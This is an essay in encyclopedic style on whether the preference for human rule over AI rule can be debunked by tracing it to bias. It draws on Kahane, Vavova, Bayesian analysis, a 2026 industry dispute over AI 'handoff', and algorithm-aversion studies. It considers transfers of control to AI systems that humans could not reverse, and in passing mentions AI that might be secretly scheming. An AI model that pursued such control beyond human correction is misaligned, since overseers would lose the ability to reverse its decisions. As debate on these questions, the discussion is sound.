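# Genealogical debunking of the preference for human rule over AI rule

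## What the preference for human rule is, and who disputes it

The preference for human rule is the view that people, rather than AI systems, should decide how a society is run. Some critics think this view rests on bias. They point to loyalty to one's own kind, reluctance to give up what one already has, or a suspicion of outsiders inherited from our ancestors, and conclude that the preference is unjustified. Philosophers call this genealogical debunking, because the critic attacks a belief by tracing its origins. The dispute is about who should govern. Whether AI should replace humanity is a separate question, since a person can find that idea repugnant and still want AI systems in charge.

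In one thought experiment, a country can permanently replace its government with a group of AI systems whose aims are good for everyone their decisions affect. The systems govern better than any human government has. They see recessions coming, their courts make fewer mistakes, and they stay out of unwise wars. No election or court could remove them or reverse their decisions. A reader accepts all of this as stipulated and still rejects the arrangement.

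People have seriously made proposals similar to this one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Alexander suggested prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thought the promised utopia looked closer to a dystopia. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) recoiled from the same passage, although he considers Alexander a role model as a writer.

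### The terms of the dispute

Under human rule, humans make, or can overturn, the decisions that determine how society is run, whereas under AI rule, AI systems make those decisions and humans cannot overturn them. Human rule therefore allows a good deal of automation. For example, a central bank could let an AI system set interest rates, as long as a parliament could take that power back.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position might keep the legal power to overturn any decision but have no idea which ones to overturn. Humans would still rule formally, but it is less clear whether they would rule in practice.

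A handoff (some writers say "handover") is a deliberate or gradual transfer of high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems. Alexander's prompt would be a deliberate one. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes the gradual kind in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even with AI's help. Human managers would only slow such a firm down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to step back. If the same thing happened across the economy, humans would lose their primacy over commerce without anyone having chosen this.

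In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says he would welcome a gradual handoff if the AI systems were good enough. In one version, AI systems receive political rights, become very numerous, and eventually make nearly every important decision. He thinks even a gradual handoff would include some discrete steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. He also compares handoff to representative democracy, in which voters hand power to the people they elect. Because voters can remove their representatives, the comparison fits AI rule badly. It better describes a handoff that humans can reverse, which would still count as human rule.

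Well-aligned AI is AI whose aims are in fact good for those it affects, whether or not anyone can confirm it. Alexander's condition does not distinguish between an AI system being aligned and people having confirmed that it is. People can conclude that a system is aligned and be wrong, and Teslo asks in passing how anyone could ever determine this. The AI in the imaginary country is stipulated to be well aligned, but no actual electorate would have that assurance.

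### Four things the preference can mean

The reader who says no may do so because she predicts that AI rule would go badly, but the terms of the case exclude that outcome. If this prediction is her only reason, she should either change her answer or admit that she does not believe the terms. Probably a fair number of people who refuse offers in thought experiments disbelieve the terms without saying so.

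She may instead hold a conditional preference, which she would drop given, for example, proof that the AI is well aligned. This is easy to confuse with the prediction, but someone can think that AI rule would probably go well and still want to wait because a mistake would be permanent. Supporters of handoff can also hold a conditional preference. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AI systems are not secretly scheming. He also wants a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. He and a cautious opponent may disagree only about how much proof is enough.

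Others think that only humans have the right to govern humans, however good the alternative. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to the Book of Genesis and argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots. Ball made a secular argument to a Harvard audience, saying that humanity's history of building society and civilization justifies its continued control, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. People can usually waive their rights, so someone who holds this view might accept AI rule if the population had freely voted for it, unless she thinks that no generation may give up this particular right.

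Last, the reader may have a final preference, meaning that she wants human rule for its own sake and would still want it even if she knew that AI rule produced better results. A free vote for AI rule might persuade her that the new government was legitimate, but she would still think that something had been lost. People often feel this way about smaller matters. According to Mills, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that people will often want to make a decision themselves even when an AI system would decide better.

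People mix these positions in ordinary speech. Teslo, for example, doubts that anyone could verify an AI's benevolence, which is a reason to wait. She also asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and that question would remain even if an AI's benevolence could be verified.

### The three proposed origins

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what causes people to hold it. Suppose a juror feels certain of a defendant's guilt and then learns that her certainty comes entirely from her dislike of his accent. He may well be guilty. But she would have felt just as certain if he were innocent, so her certainty is no longer a reason to think he is guilty.

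Critics of the preference for human rule propose three causes of this kind. The first is in-group loyalty, which means favouring members of one's own group because they are members, and here the group is the human species. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Humans now hold power, so handing it to AI looks like a loss. The third is an evolved distrust of outsiders, which may have protected early humans from hostile strangers and which AI systems now trigger.

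None of these explanations applies to every version of the preference. In-group loyalty is a natural explanation of the final preference and of the claim that only humans may govern humans, since both depend on who the rulers are. It does much less to undermine a prediction based on how AI systems have behaved in tests, because a person can be loyal to her species and still read a test result correctly. Loss aversion bears most directly on the conditional preference. It might explain why someone demands near-certainty before humans give up control, when she would ask for far less before taking control away from AI systems that already had it. Evolved distrust would explain suspicion, so it threatens the prediction and the demand for proof, but not the preference of someone who trusts the AI completely and still rejects its rule.

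A critic can ask whether the causes of a belief have anything to do with its truth, but the final preference is neither true nor false. The critic therefore has to target some belief behind it, for example that human rule is worth wanting for its own sake, and some people who have the preference may hold no such belief.

### The dispute of November 2026

In his Harvard lecture on October 22, 2026, Ball used the phrase "silent consensus" for the expectation that human primacy will end, which he considers common in the AI industry but mostly whispered or left unsaid. He opposes it. Executives of the large AI companies also took up the question that autumn. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the DealBook Summit that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", as Castro reported. Altman also said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency, control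 and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Neither Altman nor Wang named Anthropic.

Mills's report for the news site Axios followed on November 25. She cited people familiar with internal discussions, and wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She linked this to Amodei's remarks in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI in public, and that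 the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He denied wanting humans to surrender any free will and called government by AI a terrible idea for the same reasons that autocracy is. He said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He described his views on AI completing tasks as mixed and no different from those of other companies. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson told Castro that it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

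Given Amodei's distinction, his February remark is weak evidence that he favours AI rule, because a self-driving car is compatible with human rule if a legislature can order it off the road. A passage from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills also cites, is stronger evidence. In it he suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles that derive from human values. Whether that would be AI rule depends on whether humans could overturn the distribution.

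Other readers disagreed about whether Amodei's record supported his denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that the denial matched everything he knew of Amodei's public statements. The nearest thing to a counterexample he found was the slide, which he dated to 2023. He doubted, though, that any company building superintelligence has a workable alternative to handoff. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and pointed to what he called much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

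It is uncertain how many people in the field want a handoff. Ball told Mills that the silent consensus was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Both are impressions from people who oppose the idea. Ball added that those who share the consensus do not always think it good. Teslo gives the example of an employee of a large AI lab who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He was forecasting a handoff with some resignation, and such forecasts are easy to count as support.

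### The main participants

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they want humans in charge. The writers who have done most to question or defend that starting point are mostly not company executives.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that much of the fear of AI is partiality toward our own kind, and he prefers to think of AI systems as humanity's descendants. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Mechanize, doubts that impartial moral principles can support favouring humans as such over AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues for handing rule over to AI systems, mainly because they could become wiser, more capable and faster decision-makers than people.

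Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, has examined how much of the wish to control AI comes from fear of what is different, and how much of it is still justified after scrutiny. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, co-wrote an influential account of how humans could gradually lose power. He has also applied the debunking method to people who welcome AI successors, asking what makes their ideas spread.

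The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who died in 2003, defended loyalty to human beings as something that needs no impartial justification. In his best-known work on debunking, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane asked what must be true of a belief's causes for them to count against it. He did not write about AI rule in that work.

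## How the origin of a belief can undermine it

Every belief has causes, including beliefs that are true and well supported. The MIT philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. His memory that the baby is named Owen sustains this belief and is also a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. So pointing out that a belief has a cause does not discredit it. A critic who wants to debunk the preference for human rule has to find a cause of the wrong kind and show that the belief has no better support.

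### Kahane's schema

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) reduces arguments of this kind to two premises and a conclusion. S stands for any person, p for any claim, and X for the process that gave S the belief that p.

- **Causal premise:** X explains why S believes that p.
- **Epistemic premise:** X is an off-track process.
- **Conclusion:** S's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process would produce a belief whether or not the belief was true. In Kahane's simplest example, someone flips a coin to decide what to believe. A coin flipped to decide whether a bridge is safe is as likely to come up heads for a rotten bridge as for a sound one. Most off-track processes are not random, though. Kahane also describes a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much. Critics similarly suspect that supporters of human rule would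 side with human rulers whatever those rulers had done.

Appeals to origins often go wrong, and Kahane illustrates this with Karl Marx. Marx suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease was the source of his views on alienation, the estrangement of workers from their work and from each other. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject those views because of the disease. Marx gave reasons for them, and a critic has to find flaws in those reasons. A critic who skips that step commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when its origin has no bearing on its truth. The person with the coin offers no reasons, so a critic can assess only the origin of her belief.

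Information about an off-track origin is an undercutting defeater, so it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Katia Vavova (2014) gives an everyday example in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*. You believe the wall in front of you is green, and then your optometrist says that you seem to be blue-green colour-blind. The test results contain no information about the wall, which may well be green, but you can no longer rely on how it looks to you. Kahane notes that on some theories you were justified until you heard the news. He thinks that on any plausible theory you are not justified in keeping the belief afterwards unless you have other grounds for it.

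### Other support for the belief

Every belief has off-track factors somewhere in its history, so a critic must do more than find one. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, and then he would not have come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not undermine his belief. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process leave no space for processes that do track the truth.

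The same can happen with beliefs about AI. Suppose a woman began to read about AI safety because she grew up on films about murderous robots. She then studied how AI systems had behaved in tests and concluded that AI rule would go badly. The test results explain her conclusion, even though the films prompted her to look into the matter.

The philosopher William FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, makes this point about moral beliefs in general. A mathematician who believes there are infinitely many prime numbers will cite Euclid's proof if you ask her why. A full explanation of her belief includes the fact that she recognised a sound proof, and nobody can tell whether to include that fact without checking the proof. FitzPatrick, who thinks there are objective moral truths, argues that moral beliefs may work the same way. If so, we could accept an evolutionary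 account of how humans became able to make moral judgements and still not know why a particular person makes a particular judgement today. He admits that this is only one possibility, and that sceptics about moral truth will look only for causes.

If FitzPatrick is right, the debunker may have to examine the political case for human rule, and find it bad, before she can say that bias explains why people accept it. This would make her method less attractive, since part of its appeal is that it seems to avoid a long argument about the merits of human rule.

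A person can also find good reasons for a belief after forming it. If Marx's illness did give him his views, it may also have driven him to look for arguments, and good arguments may then have kept him convinced. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. He distinguishes it from post hoc rationalisation, in which off-track influences also shape the supposed justification. Someone who rationalises accepts an argument because she already wants its conclusion.

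An observer cannot easily tell which of these has happened, but it helps to check whether the person applies the same argument elsewhere. Suppose a man recoils from AI rule and later defends his reaction by saying that rulers whom nobody can remove tend to become worse. The argument probably contributes to his opposition if he also opposes human rulers whom nobody can remove, but probably does not if he makes an exception for a human dictator he admires.

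A defender might object that even a rationaliser can hit on a good argument, so critics should address the argument rather than the psychology behind it. Kahane answers that whether someone's belief is justified is a different question from whether it could be justified. The man who admires dictators may have stated a sound argument that would justify somebody else in holding the same belief. Kahane adds that people defend some values by appeal to others, but eventually they can only appeal to an intuition, such as that pain is bad in itself. If a critic debunks such an intuition, the belief that rests on it may have no support left, and there is little point in looking for a new justification because the intuition was the only reason to suspect that the belief was true.

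A final preference for human rule is more vulnerable to genealogical debunking than a prediction is, because a prediction can rest on tests, incidents and historical comparisons. Someone with a final preference can appeal to dignity or self-government, but she may soon reach an intuition that she cannot defend further.

### What a successful argument would establish

According to Kahane, showing that a belief is unjustified at most improves the standing of the opposite view relative to it. It does not show that the belief is false, or that anyone would be justified in believing the opposite. A critic who debunked every argument and intuition in favour of human rule would therefore still need a positive case to show that AI rule is better, such as the claim by Bentham's Bulldog that AI systems could become wiser and faster decision-makers than people. Kahane adds that the beliefs on both sides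 of a dispute may have debunking explanations.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that evolutionary explanations establish even less than this. Kahane discusses his work on attitudes to time, including many people's preference for great agony in the distant future over a weaker pain soon, which Parfit considered irrational. Parfit saw that evolution could easily explain this attitude, but he called the explanation neutral about whether the attitude is justified. It only rules out the argument that the attitude must be justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have it whether or not it was justified.

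Kahane replies that this is too weak. An evolutionary explanation cannot show that an attitude itself is unjustified, he argues, but it can leave people unjustified in believing that the attitude is justified. If they had only an intuition to go on, the question is not open in the way Parfit suggests, because they have no other source of support to consider.

Applied to human rule, Parfit's view would rule out only an appeal to popularity. If evolution would have made nearly everyone reject AI rule regardless of its merits, a poll showing that they do is not evidence that they are right. On Kahane's view, each person also has to stop relying on her own intuition. Kahane's view seems more plausible, since it would be odd if an explanation discredited a million people's intuitions as evidence but not one's own. But Parfit's view is accurate for someone who also has arguments for human rule,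 because the evolutionary explanation does not settle whether those arguments are good.

### The argument in probabilities

The discussion so far has treated a belief as either justified or not. *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* (Yeo, 2021) treats debunking as a change in how confident a person should be, so a debunking argument can partly succeed.

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that human rule is better than AI rule, then notices that she has a strong intuition in favour of human rule. How much the intuition should change her probability depends on how likely she would be to have it if human rule were better, compared with how likely she would be to have it if human rule were not better.

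If the debunker is completely right, the two numbers are the same. Say that both are 0.9. The probability that human rule is better, given the intuition, is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

She is back where she started. The intuition is strong, and almost everyone would have it, but it carries no information.

Now suppose that she would have the intuition with probability 0.9 if human rule were better, and with probability 0.6 if it were not. The calculation becomes

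(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

This intuition is quite unreliable, since people would usually have it even if it were wrong, but it still justifies a small increase in confidence. So the critic and the defender need to argue about how well the intuition tracks the truth. The critic has to show more than that bias has some influence on it.

The same arithmetic covers a person who only half believes the debunker. Suppose she used to think she would have the intuition with probability 0.9 if human rule were better and 0.3 if it were not. Having the intuition would then have made her 0.75 confident that human rule is better. She now hears the debunking story, on which the second probability should be 0.9, and gives the story an even chance of being true. She therefore revises the second probability to 0.6, the average of 0.3 and 0.9. Her confidence that human rule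 is better falls from 0.75 to 0.6, so she still thinks it more likely than not.

To push her below 0.5 with this method alone, the critic would have to show that the intuition is more common when it is wrong. If the probability of having the intuition were 0.6 when human rule is better and 0.9 when it is not, she would end up at 0.4. An off-track process does not have this effect, just as a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is no evidence that the temperature is not 20 degrees.

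Yeo also points out that debunking affects only people who had given their intuition some weight as evidence. Someone who arrived at 0.7 by studying the record of AI systems, without counting her gut feeling, can accept the whole debunking story and stay at 0.7.

### Who has to show what

Philosophers disagree about how much a debunker has to prove. On one view, she only needs to point out that we have no independent grounds for trusting the process behind a belief. On another, she has to give positive reason to think the process has misled us.

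Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against objective values is among the best known, has defended the less demanding standard. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova reconstructs Street's principle as the claim that you cannot rationally keep a belief unless you have a good reason, independent of that belief, to think it true. Street compares a belief about a US president that someone learned at school with one that a hypnotist implanted. Teachers generally try to pass on truths, while stage hypnotists have no interest in doing so. Street thinks that natural selection resembles the hypnotist.

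Vavova objects that this principle would undermine nearly all our beliefs. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we have nothing left to check them against. Street's standard would therefore require us to give up our beliefs about tables and chairs, whether or not we knew anything about evolution. Vavova proposes instead that we cannot rationally keep a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken. She compares Street's principle to treating a belief as guilty until proven innocent, and her own to treating it as innocent until proven guilty.

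The optometrist meets Vavova's standard because she has test results, whereas a philosophical sceptic who says that all your senses might be deceiving you has no such evidence. Similarly, a critic of the preference for human rule needs evidence that the preference comes from tribal feeling and that tribal feeling is a poor guide to who should rule. It is not enough to say that the preference might have this origin.

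Vavova's standard also rules out defending a belief by appealing to luck. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that if evolution happened to give us true moral beliefs, we could count this as luck. Vavova compares him to a patient who accepts that he is colour-blind but congratulates himself on getting this particular colour right. Similarly, a supporter of human rule who admitted that an off-track process fully explained her belief could not reply that the belief luckily turned out to be true.

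It is more reasonable to read "mistaken" in Vavova's principle as "formed by an unreliable process" than as "probably false". The optometrist gives you reason to think that your colour vision is unreliable, but not that the wall is some colour other than green. Critics of human rule would likewise need to show only that the process behind the belief is unreliable on this subject. If they had to show that the belief is probably false, they would have to do what the calculation with a result of 0.4 required, and few debunking arguments could succeed.

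The term "off-track" is ambiguous, as Vavova notes, following the philosopher Matt Bedke. It can mean that the process behind a belief has turned out to be unreliable, or only that an explanation of the process does not refer to the facts the belief is about. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, describe a common argument that relies on the second meaning. According to this argument, if natural selection favoured an evaluative disposition, the truth of the ethical belief that goes with it does not help explain the advantage, so the belief could be true only by coincidence. But a process can be a fairly good guide even if the explanation of it leaves out the truth of the belief. The evolutionary history of a distrust of strangers will not include constitutional design, yet the distrust could still arise more often where unaccountable power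 is dangerous. Vavova thinks debunkers should aim for something closer to the first meaning.

Kahane limits the claim that evolution is off-track to beliefs about value. He accepts that our perception of ordinary facts is broadly reliable, because ancestors who misjudged cliffs and bears tended to die. The prediction that AI rule would go badly is a belief about facts, so a critic who wants to debunk it needs more than the premise that natural selection does not track moral truth. She has to show that people's instincts are unreliable about this kind of fact. They may well be, since our ancestors never met an AI system.

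Philosophers also disagree about how detailed the causal story has to be. Kahane calls the causal premise an extremely ambitious empirical claim and thinks the stories debunkers usually tell are a long way from establishing it. But he thinks it may be enough for the critic to make an off-track origin significantly more plausible than a truth-tracking one, without knowing exactly which evolutionary story is correct. Some philosophers say that any cause unconnected to the truth would serve equally well. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that the details still matter, and that debunkers who want the best case should also draw on history. The details matter a good deal for human rule, because different causes could lead people to different views if AI rule were already in place. Someone who prefers human rule out of loyalty to humans would presumably still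 prefer it, while someone who prefers it out of attachment to existing arrangements might come to prefer AI rule.

White doubts that a belief's origins do much to undermine it by themselves. The debate between him and Vavova begins with the case of G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, those true because of what words mean and those true because of how the world is). Harvard students tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016) explains in *Irrelevant Influences* that White thinks whatever should worry Cohen comes from other sources of doubt, such as discovering that equally able people disagree with him, and that where he studied gives him no further reason to worry.

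Vavova thinks that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is sometimes a reason for doubt in its own right. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, and seemingly even if nobody has ever contradicted you. White could reply that the reason for doubt is what we already know about hypnosis. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since Vavova agrees that many irrelevant influences are harmless. On either view, a critic of human rule has to do more than name a cause of people's preference for it. Thoughtful people also already disagree about AI rule, which gives both sides some reason for modesty even without an argument from evolution.

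Learning about the origin of a belief may sometimes cause worry without justifying giving the belief up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases. The woman whose confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.6 is arguably an example.

Vavova gives an example of a debunking argument that should work. In experiments, people who read otherwise identical CVs were more likely to favour candidates with stereotypically white names over candidates with stereotypically black names. An employer who learns this should be less confident in her own rankings. The pattern itself is evidence of error, so she does not need an evolutionary explanation. The argument is also modest, since it challenges one kind of judgement and leaves the employer plenty of other beliefs she can use to assess the challenge. Vavova suggests as a rule of thumb that debunking arguments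 become weaker as they become more ambitious, and those that target all of our values at once risk becoming arguments for general scepticism.

The equivalent experiment for AI would describe the same decisions with the same results, and change only whether a human or an AI system made them. If people still preferred the human, this would be a problem for anyone who says she cares only about results, but much less of a problem for someone with a final preference for human rule. Employers agree, at least officially, that a candidate's name is irrelevant to the job, but the two sides here dispute whether it matters that a ruler is human.

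### The argument against the preference for human rule

With these conditions added, the general argument runs as follows:

1. A person who prefers human rule relies on some belief, for example that human rule would have better results than AI rule or that it is worth wanting for its own sake.
2. In-group loyalty, loss aversion or an evolved distrust of outsiders explains why she holds this belief, and leaves no room for a process that tracks whether it is true.
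3. The process that explains her belief is off-track: it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
4. She has not acquired good reasons since then that now sustain the belief.
5. A person who learns all this about one of her beliefs, and has no other support for it, is no longer justified in holding it.
6. Therefore, once she learns this, she is not justified in holding the belief behind her preference for human rule.

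The first premise does not hold for people who simply want human rule. The second is a claim about psychology, and the critic must establish it separately for each proposed cause. Experiments can support it, but they usually measure averages, so even if a study found that people tend to favour human decision-makers, a particular supporter of human rule could still have reached her view in another way.

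Evidence about causes cannot establish the third premise by itself, because someone also has to judge whether loyalty, reluctance to lose what one has, or suspicion of strangers is a poor basis for the belief. Kahane thinks that, for beliefs about value, this premise also appears to presuppose objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. The fourth premise requires the critic to examine the arguments people actually give for human rule. The fifth premise is the least controversial.

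A more cautious critic could conclude instead that the person should be less confident in the belief. She would then need to show only that processes that don't track the truth explain a good part of it, and the defender could accept her argument and still prefer human rule.

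## What studies show about preferring human decision-makers

Researchers have rarely asked people whether they prefer human or AI rule. They have mostly asked people to choose between a person and an algorithm for smaller jobs, such as predicting a student's success, deciding on an operation or dividing up money. The answers vary a great deal.

Much of this research concerns algorithm aversion, which *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) defines as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The paper also describes softer forms, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who performs better. The strict form looks like a mistake, at least for someone who only wants the best result, but the softer forms need not be. The preference for human rule is currently a softer form, because no AI system has governed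 a country and so there is no record to compare.

### Errors by algorithms and errors by people

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which participants chose whether to be paid according to a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school and predicted how well real past students had done there. They could earn a dollar for each of ten predictions that came close enough, and chose beforehand whether their own predictions or the model's would count. Before choosing, some worked through 15 practice cases that showed them how the model did, how they did, or both. The others chose without practice.

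The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the business school task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that tested this, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than participants who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83 percent saw the model outperform the human. Even this group bet on the model less often than participants who had not seen its forecasts, although in one of the four experiments the difference could have been due to chance.

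Seeing human errors reduced people's confidence much less than seeing the model's errors did. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 participants, average confidence in the model was 3.75 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 3.34 among people who had seen only the model's. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.92 without practice and 2.78 after it, which is not a significant difference.

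In the last experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform tended to reject the model. Enjoying the challenge of forecasting doesn't explain that choice, though it might justify the choice of participants in the first experiment, who lost only about 40 cents on average by betting on themselves.

Inborn distrust alone does not explain these results well. People who had not seen the model make forecasts had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. They lost that confidence after seeing it make mistakes, perhaps because they had expected it to be nearly perfect.

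### Moral decisions

Some experiments resemble the one with identical CVs, but vary whether the decision-maker is a human or a machine. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports several of these, with online participants in the United States and Canada. Each participant read about a human or a machine and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the decision. Most of the experiments had about 240 participants, and the one comparing good and bad missile strikes had 485.

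| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving, outcome unknown | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, outcome unknown | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, average of good and bad outcomes | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Some of the descriptions favoured the human. In the failed surgery and the first missile strike, participants read that the machine totally lacked compassion, while the doctor or officer had a great capacity for it. When Bigman and Gray removed these remarks from the missile story, the gap remained (2.77 for the officer and 1.65 for the machine).

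A single success is weak evidence of reliability, so someone could approve of the child's recovery and still reasonably want a doctor to decide next time. Another experiment addressed this by giving participants success rates. When the doctor and the machine both succeeded 75 percent of the time, only 7 percent of participants chose the machine. When the doctor's rate was still 75 percent but the machine's was 95 percent, 72 percent chose the machine.

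If people cared only about results and believed the figures, they should have been indifferent when the success rates were equal, and it is unlikely that they would all have leaned the same way. Most of them evidently had some other reason for wanting a human, but gave up that preference when the gain was large enough. The 28 percent who kept the doctor may have had something like a final preference for human decisions, or they may not have believed the 95 percent figure.

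In a separate version, each participant rated only one decision-maker, and the doctor was again rated higher than the machine, at 2.94 against 2.49. Here a success rate of 95 percent instead of 75 made no detectable difference to the ratings of either the doctor or the machine, so people's neglect of a good record was not limited to machines.

Bigman and Gray think people prefer human decision-makers partly because they see machines as lacking a full mind. In the parole experiment, participants rated the machine's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5 and the human committee's at 3.70. These ratings and those of the capacity to think and plan each statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability. This evidence is only correlational, and an attempt to test the explanation directly was inconclusive. When the machine spoke with an emotional voice and described having feelings, people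 thought it somewhat more capable of feeling but not significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker.

If Bigman and Gray are right, people prefer human decision-makers because of what they believe machines lack, rather than out of loyalty, loss aversion or suspicion of outsiders. This belief is harder to dismiss as off-track, because it may well have been true of the machines in the stories, and someone might reasonably think that a parole board needs feeling to weigh a prisoner's remorse and the victims' testimony.

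### Liking humans or disliking machines

In *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, Morewedge (2022) proposes that people choose humans over algorithms because they overrate themselves and other humans, rather than because they underrate algorithms. He expects this bias in a narrower range of cases, such as when a task threatens someone's identity.

Some of the forecasting results support him. Dietvorst and colleagues paid one group for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5. This group was more confident in its own forecasts than groups paid under other rules, but it had about the same confidence in the model as they did, and it chose the model less often. People also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this compares results from separate experiments.

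The distinction matters to a critic of human rule because, if people overrate humans, loyalty to their own kind is a plausible cause, and a more likely one than an evolved distrust of outsiders.

It also matters whether people think humans perform better or simply like having them in charge. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion based on distaste for choosing an algorithm. In her preregistered online experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers, so that task showed no aversion of either kind.

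*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* found an overall preference for humans. This preference came mostly from participants who believed that human decision-makers perform better in the real world, while those who believed the opposite tended to favour algorithms. This suggests that many people choose humans because they expect humans to perform better, an expectation that evidence could change. But some of them may believe that humans perform better because they already like having humans decide.

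### Studies in which people choose the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They also cite older experiments in which participants working on logic problems agreed more with an argument if they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. Participants did so even after seeing the system make errors, which is the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. One possible reason is that participants could check the argument themselves, which they could not do with a forecast.

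People may also prefer an algorithm when both sources are equally good. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose an algorithm's recommendations over a human's 66 percent of the time after learning that the two were equally accurate on average. In the surgery experiment, the figure was 7 percent when success rates were equal. The experiments differ in many ways, most obviously in that the surgery experiment concerned a child's life rather than recommendations.

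People are not always averse to algorithms making moral decisions, however. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, had people earn money through luck, effort and talent, put them in pairs, and let them choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the earnings between them. The human was an anonymous third party with no stake in the result. The algorithm drew on the decisions of people in an earlier study. The task resembles a small tax system in that no division is objectively correct, since people disagree about whether talent or luck should count.

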